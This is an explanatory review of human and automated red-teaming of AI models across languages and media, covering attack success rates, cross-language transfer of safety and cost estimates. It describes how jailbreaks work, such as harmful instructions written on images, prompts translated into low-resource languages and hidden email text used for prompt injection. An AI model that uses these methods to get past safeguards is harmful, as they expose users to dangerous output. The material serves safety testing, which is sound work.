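# Human red-teaming of multilingual and multimodal AI models: what limits its cost and coverage

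## What is red-teaming, and which parts of it do people do?

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully, to find its failures before others do. The systems are mostly generative models, programs that learn from large amounts of data to produce text, images, speech or video on request. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming more broadly, as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI.

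Red-teaming differs from running a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the replies. Every model gets the same prompts, so the scores are easy to compare, but a benchmark only covers harms that somebody has already thought of. Microsoft's red team had tested over 100 products by October 2024, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives persuasion as an example of a harm that no benchmark covered. The team suspected that newer language models might be better at persuading people than older chatbots were, so it connected one to speech recognition and speech synthesis software and showed that the combination could conduct a spoken scam from end to end. Such exploration takes far more human effort than a benchmark run. The two methods are complementary, since a harm that red-teamers discover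 can later be added to a benchmark. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* distinguishes between them. Its table of automated safety scores, which includes one for several languages, carries a warning that these are not results of human evaluation or red-teaming.

### The loop, followed through one picture

Another of Microsoft's cases involves no attacker. The team tested whether a text-to-image generator, which draws a picture from a written description, reproduced gender stereotypes. One prompt described a secretary standing and talking to a seated boss in a conference room. It didn't specify either person's gender, so the model had to choose.

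Before anyone sends such a prompt, somebody has to **define the harm**. One picture of a male boss and a female secretary proves little, because an unbiased generator would sometimes draw that pairing. Any failure would show in the pattern over many pictures, and a person has to decide how lopsided that pattern must be before it counts. People do this step even when everything after it is automatic, because a person writes the automatic attacker's instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of such instructions affects how often attacks succeed. They took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the 45 versions to the same attacking model, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely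 led to a larger share of successful attacks than those in between, while instructions that spelled out a definition of harm led to a smaller share. Human red-teamers may well respond differently to the same instructions, since the attacker in this study was a model.

People, models or both can **write the attack**. In the office case the skill lay in leaving something out. Once a person has written one such prompt, a model can easily turn it into variants about doctors and nurses or pilots and cabin crew, and PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, has a function for this. (A human-written attack that serves as the starting point for variants is called a seed prompt.)

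Software can then **send the prompts** to the model. An image generator produces a different picture each time it gets the same prompt, so the Microsoft team sent each one 50 times to estimate how likely a failure was.

Either a person or a model can **judge the output**. The team labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. In a fully automatic loop, one model attacks, a second is tested and a third judges. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats this arrangement as standard. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that model judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. They found model judges less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and other specialised fields, where the team turned to subject experts.

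When judges differ, people have to **settle the dispute**. Two labellers might disagree about a figure whose gender is unclear, which matters little. They might also disagree about whether 45 female secretaries in 50 pictures are a stereotype or a fair likeness of the occupation. More labelling will not resolve that, so someone has to go back to the definition. Such disagreement is common in text too. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), three reviewers re-rated 1,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke an AI assistant. Agreement on how far each attempt had succeeded, including the original attacker's rating, was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the five-point ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

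The last step is to **report**. Software can log prompts and outputs, but a person has to explain what failed, for whom, and how much it matters. Feffer and colleagues argue that the report should also include the instructions, because nobody can interpret the results without them. At Microsoft, the red team's job ends with the report, and the product teams work on the fixes.

### Open attacks and innocent requests

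Many red-teaming terms imply an attacker. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Microsoft's team found a simple one in a model that accepts both pictures and text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions were written on an image.

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a file. The victim is typically the user. Language models have trouble telling their user's instructions apart from the text they are processing, so they may follow the hidden ones. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer sends an email with hidden text that leads an email-summarising assistant to show its user a malicious link.

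The prompt about the secretary and the boss belongs to neither category. The person typing it wants a picture of an office. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches such a user than when an attacker has worked to extract it, but they observe that most safety research assumes an attacker. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace this assumption to the field's origins in security. If researchers take a threat to mean a malicious person, they can easily overlook a model that stereotypes an ethnic group or marginalises a dialect.

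In practice, the line between an attack and an innocent request is unclear. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition, held in 2023, to find prompts that look safe but lead image models to produce something harmful. A participant typed a prompt, saw up to twelve images from several models, picked a harmful one and answered four questions about it. Five professional raters then checked each submission. Some participants were plainly attacking the models, for instance by asking for ketchup or red paint when they hoped to see blood. But for half of the submissions, participants reported no particular attack.

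This is where cultural knowledge comes in. The wording gives a filter little to catch, so someone has to recognise the harm in the output, and that often means knowing what the output means to the people it depicts. Nibbler's participants used the bare phrase "Friday prayers" to bring out a model's built-in assumptions, asked for scenes that break a religion's dietary rules, and showed that models represented African and Asian landmarks less well than European and North American ones. Among 657 submitted prompts that both the raters and automatic text filters considered safe, 64% had produced an image that the raters judged unsafe. (Participants had picked these images because they looked harmful, so the figure says nothing about how often ordinary prompts go wrong.)

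Raters without the relevant background may not see the harm in an image. Participants labelled 407 images as stereotypes or bias. At least one of the five raters applied that label to 150 images, but three or more raters applied it to only 3. For sexually explicit images, the count fell only from 821 to 769 with three or more raters. Quaye and colleagues suspect that personal background explains the gap for stereotypes, and they acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably much less varied than the participants. Participants may also have over-reported, since they were not penalised for rejected submissions, and the counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

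The language of a prompt can be enough to make an image generator produce stereotypes. *SoS* (2026), an analysis of image generators across languages, found trees in more than 68% of one model's images from Finnish prompts, typically in snowy forest scenes. It also found saris in over 16% of the descriptions of another model's images from Hindi prompts. Few Finns will mind the trees, but judging whether the saris are a problem requires someone who knows how Hindi speakers would react to them.

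### What an attack success rate counts

The usual summary of a red-teaming exercise is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of goals tried, that produce the unwanted behaviour. A goal is what the attacker wants, such as instructions for a phishing website, and an attacker may make many attempts at one goal. Counting by attempt and counting by goal can therefore give very different rates for the same model.

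If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$ and 392 attempts per goal, the success rate is 1% per attempt and 98% per goal.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 0.89 and an older one had 0.31. The researchers behind that comparison drew 392 replies per goal for the new method and kept the most promising, but drew only one for the older method, at the end of its search. The two rates therefore measured different things, and the gap between them does not show which method is better.

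The success rate per attempt and the success rate per goal can't be calculated from each other without knowing how successes are spread across the goals. Suppose there are 100 goals with 50 attempts at each. If 20 goals are achieved on every attempt and the other 80 never are, both rates are 20%. If every goal is achieved on a fifth of its attempts, the rate per attempt is still 20%, but the rate per goal is practically 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in experiments on two Llama 2 models. As they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's replies more random, the average rate per attempt stayed at around 20% except at the highest settings, while the share of goals with at least one success in 49 attempts kept rising.

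They also sent each of 160 undisguised prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times at high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The study that supplied the prompts had reported 31% for that model with one try each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries, though with a slightly different judge. Much of the apparent success of clever attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts. The success rate per attempt is closer to what an ordinary user will encounter, while the rate per goal is closer to what a determined attacker can achieve, as long as the number of attempts is also reported.

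Either figure also depends on the judge. If the true attack success rate is $\alpha$, a judge that recognises a share $t$ of successful attacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failed ones will report $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$ on average. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. If the judge has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ on the first system, it will report 60% on average. If it has $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the second, it will report 46%. The second system then looks clearly safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

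### From crowdworkers to mixed teams

Two studies from 2022 took opposite approaches, one automated and one manual. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a classifier, a smaller model trained to spot offensive text, to judge the replies; 3.7% of the questions (18,444) drew an offensive reply. They offered the method as a complement to manual testing. Later that year, Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), who rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful. Both rates are per attempt, but they are not comparable because the judges and tasks were so different. In August 2023, red-teaming became a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people tested models from eight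 developers, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*; the organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counts 17,469 conversations. The 2024 event focused on the procedure for reporting flaws in a single model rather than on one-off provocations, as CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes. Research has since moved largely towards automation, which accounts for 190 of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, while developers combine automated and human testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces a model trained to attack other models, which the company uses alongside human and outside testers because human exercises take too long to design and run. For a more recent model, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* also reports internal and external jailbreak testing and new rounds of automated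 attacks.

### More tests, and not many more people

Red-teamers want coverage, which means testing for as many as possible of the harms a system could do. Adding languages and media multiplies what they have to test. Here, a test cell is one combination of language, medium and type of harm. Ten types of harm in English text make ten cells, while the same ten in 20 languages and four media (text, images, speech and video) make 800.

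The supply of red-teamers has not kept up with the need. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that people who can do expert red-teaming at scale work mainly for AI developers. Public exercises bring in somewhat more people, and one that Singapore's government ran with partners in late 2024 covered nine countries and languages. But most red-teaming datasets are still in English, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note, and Nibbler, which was open to anyone with an internet connection, drew a negligible share of its visitors from Africa. Microsoft's team tested its multilingual Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English.

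Software can write and send prompts for all 800 cells, but a person still has to decide what counts as harm in, say, Amharic requests for images, and judge the unclear results. More computing power does not increase the number of people who can do this. They need to read Amharic, know how its speakers would interpret an image, and understand the type of harm at issue.

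## Must every language and every medium be tested separately?

Whether all 800 cells need separate tests depends on how far failures carry over from one cell to another. If each language, medium and type of harm raised or lowered a model's failure rate by a fixed amount, 32 numbers would describe all 800 cells: a starting rate for one cell, and adjustments for the 19 other languages, three other media and nine other harms. A tester could estimate these numbers from a small sample of cells and calculate the failure rates for the rest. This shortcut fails if combinations behave differently from their parts, for example if a model is safe with Slovenian text and with English pictures but not with Slovenian pictures.

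Testers already rely on results carrying over from tested languages to untested ones, because most languages are never tested. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The evidence partly supports this reliance. A model's general tendency to refuse and the difficulty of a particular request carry over fairly well, but the effect of combining a language with a medium does not.

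### Do English results predict results in other languages?

Early studies suggested that models are less safe in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train and test models on. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that when Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into such languages in 2023, the rate at which the prompts got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. A year later, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource ones to draw harmful content. If this pattern held generally, a tester could estimate a model's safety in an untested language from the amount of text available in that language.

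Later results are less consistent. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) tested five models with 100 harmful prompts in each of the 24 official EU languages. Attacks succeeded more often in lower-resource languages on only two of the models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), where people annotated the replies, safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, but the results of the two models tested differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. A tester could not have predicted that gap just from knowing that Kiswahili has less text than English. Word order doesn't seem to help with prediction either. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), by Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual data, reports that it had no meaningful effect.

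The broadest direct test of whether safety in English carries over to other languages is an October 2026 study of ten models in 79 languages. For each model, the study took the harmful prompts that the model had answered safely in English and measured how often they got past its safeguards in other languages. The mean rate ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% across the models, so a safe answer in English is weak evidence that a model will answer the same prompt safely in another language.

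These rates are easy to misread because nine of the ten models change rank depending on how the rate is calculated. Changing the denominator alone can change the ranking. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, model A answers 90 safely in English and fails on 27 of those in Thai, while model B answers 60 safely in English and fails on 21 of those in Thai. Model A has the lower bypass rate as a share of the prompts it answered safely in English (30% against 35%), but the higher rate as a share of all 100 prompts (27% against 21%).

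A bypass rate also counts only the prompts that go from safe in English to unsafe in the other language, not the reverse. A model might fail on 30 of 100 prompts in English and on 20 in Bengali, with 10 of the Bengali failures on prompts it handled safely in English. Its bypass rate for Bengali would be 14% (10 of 70), even though it is safer in Bengali. And since more prompts get through when they are simply tried again, the fair comparison is with a second round of attempts in English.

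*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini in nine language configurations, and the model refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in each. When a model refuses nearly everything, its results in one language predict its results in others simply because they vary so little, and the differences are too small to rank the languages reliably.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

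A model's failure rate in Swahili can combine several causes: the model may be unsafe in any language, the prompts may be hard to refuse, or the model may be less safe in Swahili than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Here, models replace pupils, harmful prompts replace exam questions, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer.

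They sent 315 prompts, each in ten languages, to 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most models at four settings of randomness, which made 61 configurations, and collected ten replies per prompt from each, about 1.9 million in total. GPT-5.2 judged the replies. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

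where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Four quantities do most of the work:

- $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety, whatever the language.
- $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is how much harder the language makes every prompt.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is how much harder this prompt is in this language than everything else would predict.

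The term $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts a model's safety for a given language, and $\alpha_i$ reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are all zero.

Take $\alpha = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and a model whose safety exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 2. It responds safely 88% of the time in English. A language with $\gamma = 0.5$ lowers that to 82% for this prompt and has a comparable effect on all the others, which a tester could learn from a modest sample. If this prompt also has $\tau = 2$ in that language, the figure falls to 38%, and only a test of this prompt in this language would reveal it. Carry-over is good to the extent that $\tau$ and $\delta$ are small. (The method pulls most values of $\tau$ towards zero unless the data strongly suggest otherwise, so it leans somewhat towards finding carry-over.)

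Zhang and colleagues found that safety is mainly one-dimensional, meaning that models that refuse one type of harm generally refuse the others. They used factor analysis, which estimates how many separate traits are needed to explain a pattern of results. The strongest factor was 7.37 times as large as the next one. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, just above their cut-off of 3. The sample may also exaggerate the result. It contains 16 distinct models, and one family that fails on everything can make safety look like a single trait. Some Grok configurations failed up to 28.1% of the time, while no configuration from any other family exceeded 11.8%.

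The results for languages contradict the simple rule about resources. English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. If each model is counted only once, English was worst for six of 16 models. The difference was large for the Grok models that answer without extended reasoning, which failed on 35.4% of attempts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The difference can't matter much in practice for DeepSeek, whose overall failure rate was about 3%. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, also found a Llama model that fails most in English, and concluded that English results do not predict those in other languages.

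The same number of configurations, 22 of 53, failed most in English on XSafety. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones in the group. XSafety had six different languages and only one reply per prompt, so noise may account for part of the change. Still, a tester who had used the first set of prompts to decide which models needed extra testing in English would often have chosen wrongly for the second.

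### Predicting a language nobody has tested

Zhang and colleagues also hid one language at a time and predicted its results from the other nine. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe reply received a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The hidden languages averaged 0.875, ranging from 0.765 to 0.910. Predictions based only on each model's average failure rate scored 0.701.

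This is the best evidence for carry-over, but AUC depends only on ranking. If a new language made every reply riskier by the same margin, the AUC could stay at 0.875 while the failure rate tripled. A tester can therefore use the method to predict which prompts and models are most likely to fail in an untested language, but a good AUC doesn't show that it can predict how often they will fail. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare the method with a simpler alternative, each prompt's average failure rate in the other nine languages. Most of the improvement over 0.701 may come from knowing which prompts tend to cause failures in any language.

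Including the prompt-specific gaps, $\tau$, did not improve these predictions. The AUC was 0.875 with or without them, because testers cannot estimate a language's gaps before collecting results in it. When Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the results, leaving some from every language, including $\tau$ raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939, so the gaps are real. The largest gaps were more often in prompts about theft and weapons than in those about discrimination, but language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in $\tau$. Knowing that a prompt concerned theft in Swahili, for example, would have been little help in predicting its $\tau$.

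Research on models' internals offers a possible reason why carry-over is partial. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. The researchers derived the pattern from English prompts and used it to switch off refusals in other languages with near-perfect success. The refusal mechanism therefore seems to be shared across languages, but it is of little use if a model doesn't detect that a request is harmful, and the models separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. In Yoruba, two of the three models complied with 82.9% and 74.9% of harmful prompts. Yoruba was a clear outlier among the 14 languages, and *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether it is exceptional or typical of low-resource languages.

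### Pictures change the picture for languages

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested combinations of languages and media. They drew three samples of 140 harmful English prompts each and machine-translated them into Czech, German, Spanish, French, Slovenian and Valencian. They gave each prompt, in all seven languages, to three models in four forms: as typed text, as an image of the text in black on white, and in both forms again with a standard jailbreak instruction in front. This produced 11,760 conversations per sample, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

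The table gives the attack success rate for the two forms without the jailbreak instruction, with one attempt per prompt. The number before each arrow is for typed text, and the number after it is for the same text as an image.

| Model | English | Spanish | Czech | Slovenian | Valencian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% → 5% | 1% → 10% | 1% → 15% | 2% → 21% | 1% → 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11% → 4% | 2% → 4% | 4% → 19% | 5% → 22% | 3% → 6% |
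| Qwen2-VL | 2% → 3% | 1% → 2% | 2% → 22% | 9% → 29% | 5% → 16% |

GPT-4.1 mini had a rate of 1% on English text, 1% on Valencian text and 5% on English images. Its rate on Valencian images was 32%, though a tester would have predicted about 5% from the other three results. Testing every language in text and every medium in English would have missed the model's worst result. Switching from text to images made Llama 4 Scout safer in English but much less safe in Slovenian, so even the direction of the effect depends on the language.

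Derner and Batistič did not control for translation quality, and they acknowledge that translation errors could have raised or lowered the rates. This matters more for comparing Valencian with English than for comparing Valencian text with Valencian images, which used the same translation.

The more serious limitation is that the images contain only writing, as in the jailbreak that Microsoft's team found, so the experiment has little to do with photographs or drawings. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of image on 11 open models. When the harm in a request lay mainly in the image, attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time with pure pictures, 35.5% with images of text and 40.1% with a picture and text together. A tester who used only images of text would have overestimated the risk from ordinary pictures on these models.

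One benchmark has 100,440 pairs of an image and a text, in ten languages and eight types of harm. In about half the pairs the harm is mainly in the image, and in the others it is mainly in the text, with a harmless picture alongside. The effect of language depended on where the harm was. When it was in the image, attacks succeeded more often in English and Chinese (34.4%) than in the other eight languages (31.7%). When it was in the text, they succeeded less often in English and Chinese (44.1% against 47.9%). These differences nearly cancel out when the two halves are averaged, giving 39.3% for English and Chinese and 40.0% for the other languages.

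This reversal is itself only an average. It appeared in five of the seven model families, while Gemma 3 was less safe in English and Chinese on both halves and Qwen3-VL was less safe in the other languages on both. The "other" languages include German, French, Spanish and Japanese, so the comparison has little bearing on languages such as Swahili. Nor do the figures show that text is generally more dangerous than images, because the two halves contain different requests. (The data company Appen also found text-only attacks slightly more successful than multimodal ones.)

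Test results from an older version of a model are also an unreliable guide to a newer one. Shi and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen models. The overall attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 46.5% and then to 31.3%, but when the harm was in the text, the gap separating English and Chinese from the other languages grew from 2.5 points to 7.0 and then 11.9. A tester who assumed that the gap measured on the first generation still held would have underestimated it almost fivefold on the third.

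### Speech, and six seconds of silence

Far less testing has been done on speech. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found that only 8% reported any safety evaluation beyond English. They then built RedVox, a benchmark of harmful and stereotyping requests in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Volunteers recorded the harmful part of each request in their own voices, and each recording was paired with a short typed question. The released version has 3,414 entries and 26 voices.

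Eight models gave unsafe replies to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% of requests in other languages. Every model showed this gap, except Gemini 3.1 Pro in Spanish. The gap was widest in some open models. Voxtral's unsafe rate reached 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 points above its English rate. A tester might have expected similar results across all five languages, because they are closely related and have plenty of training data. The comparison is slightly uneven because English volunteers covered about twice as many source prompts as each of the other groups, but the team's regressions support the overall result.

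To isolate the effect of the medium, Savoldi and colleagues also typed the whole request and attached an audio clip containing only silence or background noise. In four of the five open models, this raised the share of unsafe or borderline replies above the level for the same text alone, by up to 20 points for Voxtral. When a volunteer spoke the harmful part, the share was generally higher still. A tester could reasonably predict from these results that an open speech model will be less safe with speech than with text, but not by how much, because the difference varied too much between models. RedVox has no requests made entirely by voice, which is how many people would use such a model.

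Tool use may also need separate tests. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), harmful requests led ten models to use a tool 46.9% of the time in English and 67.4% in other languages. Judging only the text of the final answer would miss this difference.

### Bad translations and failed answers

Some apparent differences between languages come from bad translations rather than safeguards, and these can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Native speakers checked 945 of the translated prompts that Zhang and colleagues used and rated 40 as poor or unintelligible. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car had become one about warming up a car. Models often answered it, and its $\tau$ in Bengali was the second largest in the study. A tester unaware of the error would have concluded that the models were unusually willing to help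 with car theft in Bengali. Overall, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$.

In another study, poor translation probably hid failures. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports harmful replies in 75.8% of conversations led by human translators and 59.8% of conversations that used machine-translated prompts. The human translators' conversational skill may explain part of the difference, since results varied widely even between people working in the same language.

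Even a perfect translation may not be an equivalent prompt. The native speakers examined 30 prompts that had flawless translations but very large gaps. In 12 of them, they saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution or wording that seemed less threatening in their own language.

A model can also seem safe in a language because it can't write well enough in that language to produce the harmful content. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of a small Llama model with 100 harmful requests in six languages. Some asked for copyrighted song lyrics, which the model supplied in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. The researchers dropped those requests because they measured ability instead of safety, and including them would have made the model look less safe in English and safer in Yoruba.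 On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 in 375 attempts across the other five languages.

Counting refusals does not reliably show whether a model is safe in a language, because a model that does not understand a harmful prompt neither refuses nor helps. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that models which refused up to 69% of harmful prompts in English refused as few as 0% in Yoruba, and attributes this to their not understanding the prompts. Native speakers who read models' replies for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found repetition, sudden switches of language and corrupted script as well as unsafe answers.

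Long, elaborate attacks seem especially prone to this confusion. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), two small models often gave more harmful answers outside English when asked directly, but less harmful ones when the request was wrapped in a role-play. Even with refusals excluded, the average harm score for role-play attacks fell from 73 out of 100 in English to between 51 and 55 in other languages. The researchers suspect that the models followed the role-play less well in those languages. They also note that many languages need more tokens (the word fragments that models process) for the same content, so their 768-token limit cut off more of the non-English answers and made them look less harmful. Shi and colleagues' 256-token limit may also have hidden some non-English failures.

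The remedy is to judge separately whether each reply is harmful and whether it addresses the request. Savoldi and colleagues did this, and counted harmless replies to misunderstood requests separately as "safe by accident". GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate of their eight models, 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its replies were safe only by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that misunderstanding did not explain why Grok seemed safer outside English. Only 2.2% of the replies they audited showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one point. The problem thus seems much smaller for large commercial text models than for small open models or speech. Shi and colleagues warn that as models get better at reading pictures in more languages, failures that misunderstanding now hides will probably start to appear.

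### What to predict and what to test

A tester with reliable results in several languages can predict which prompts are most likely to cause failures in a new one, and roughly which models will do worst. These predictions help decide where scarce speakers of the language should start. Testers still need a sample in the language itself, because the overall failure rate may be higher or lower than in English, and the amount of training text does not reliably predict which. They should sample each model separately, because two models behaved so differently in Kiswahili.

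One sample might be enough for several closely related languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a safety filter that worked nearly as well on Assamese and Sindhi when trained on Hindi as when trained on those languages directly. But a filter only has to recognise harmful text, and RedVox's results for Western European languages are a reason not to assume that results for chat models also carry over between related languages. A single language may also need more than one sample. *Minionese*, a benchmark in 18 languages, found different weaknesses when prompts used another script, mixed languages or imitated the stilted style of a translation.

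Combinations of language and medium need fresh tests because the studies above found failures in them that could not have been predicted from either one alone. Prompts whose meaning depends on local knowledge also need fresh tests. Each major new version of a model does too, at least on the cells where the previous version was weak or merely incompetent.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from prompts first written in English. Experiments with these prompts can test whether a known harm also occurs in Amharic, but they cannot reveal harms that an Amharic speaker would think of and an English speaker would not. Statistical models cannot predict failure rates for those harms either, because nobody has written the prompts.

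## What does human red-teaming cost, and where does the effort go?

People have to do at least part of the testing in each new language, each combination of language and medium, and each major model version. For one language and one version, the cost is roughly

$$C = F + A\,w + N\,r\,c$$

- $F$ is the fixed cost of starting in a language: finding people, training them and writing guidelines.
- $A$ is the number of attacks, and $w$ is the cost of writing one.
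- $N$ is the number of outputs, $r$ is the number of people who judge each output, and $c$ is the cost of one judgement.

A team can reuse its guidelines, and often its people and attacks, so it doesn't have to pay the full $C$ again for every language and version. But it still has to judge each new model's replies, since they differ from the old model's.

Outputs usually outnumber attacks, since each attack produces one output per repeat on each model. Microsoft's team sent each of its office prompts to an image generator 50 times, so someone had 50 images to label for every prompt.

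### Sixty-five ratings per prompt

A study by the data company Appen is a useful example for the formula because its size is well documented. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 experienced red-teamers wrote 726 prompts in US English, aimed at illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half of the prompts combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only counterpart that used the same attack strategy. Software sent every prompt to four models, producing 2,904 replies. Another 17 people rated how harmful the replies were on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written them or whether the prompt had included an image.

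The raters produced 47,408 ratings, or about 16 per reply and 65 per prompt. Nearly every rater must have rated nearly every reply. If a rating took 30 seconds, judging alone took about 395 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

If each prompt took 15 minutes to write, the red-teamers spent 182 hours writing, less than half the time spent on judging. Writing would have taken as long as judging only at 33 minutes per prompt. But this balance depends heavily on the design. The table varies the number of models and raters while keeping the 726 prompts and both assumed times the same.

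| Design | Writing | Judging | Judging's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 16 raters per reply (as run) | 182 hours | 395 hours | 69% |
| Four models, three raters | 182 hours | 73 hours | 29% |
| One model, 16 raters | 182 hours | 99 hours | 35% |
| One model, three raters | 182 hours | 18 hours | 9% |

Judging therefore takes most of the time when researchers compare several models and want precise ratings, while writing takes most of it when a developer tests one model with a small panel. A team that wants to save time should first work out which case applies to it.

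Cutting the panel from 16 raters to three saves 322 hours in the four-model design. Van Doren and Ford's raters mostly agreed, so the extra raters probably changed few verdicts on these prompts. A small panel may be enough for a plainly illegal request, but it is riskier for stereotypes, where one rater's dissent may be the only sign of a problem. A study could also start with two raters and add a third only when they disagree. If they disagreed on a fifth of the replies, judging would take 53 hours.

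Adding ten languages on Appen's original design would take 3,951 more hours of judging and 1,815 more hours of writing, plus a fixed cost for each language. At $18 an hour, the rate Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) paid annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a safety benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, those hours would cost roughly $104,000. Experienced red-teamers probably charge more than annotators, but a large developer could afford even three times that rate.

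The same is true of a much larger programme. Appen's prompts covered six test cells (one language, two media and three types of harm), with an average of 121 prompts in each. Testing all 800 cells from the earlier example at that rate would take 96,800 prompts. With one model and three raters per reply, writing the prompts would take 24,200 hours and judging the replies 2,420, which would cost about $480,000 at $18 an hour. Those 26,620 hours are hard to staff because every version of the model needs about 1,330 hours from speakers of each of the 20 languages.

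These figures are too low for speech and video. A rater can skim a written reply, but has to listen to a recording or watch a clip. If each of Appen's replies had been a one-minute video, with 30 seconds to decide afterwards, judging would have taken 1,185 hours instead of 395. Writing the attacks may also take longer, because a multimodal attack needs a picture as well as words. Appen's red-teamers made their own images or chose them from approved libraries.

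### Testing the next version

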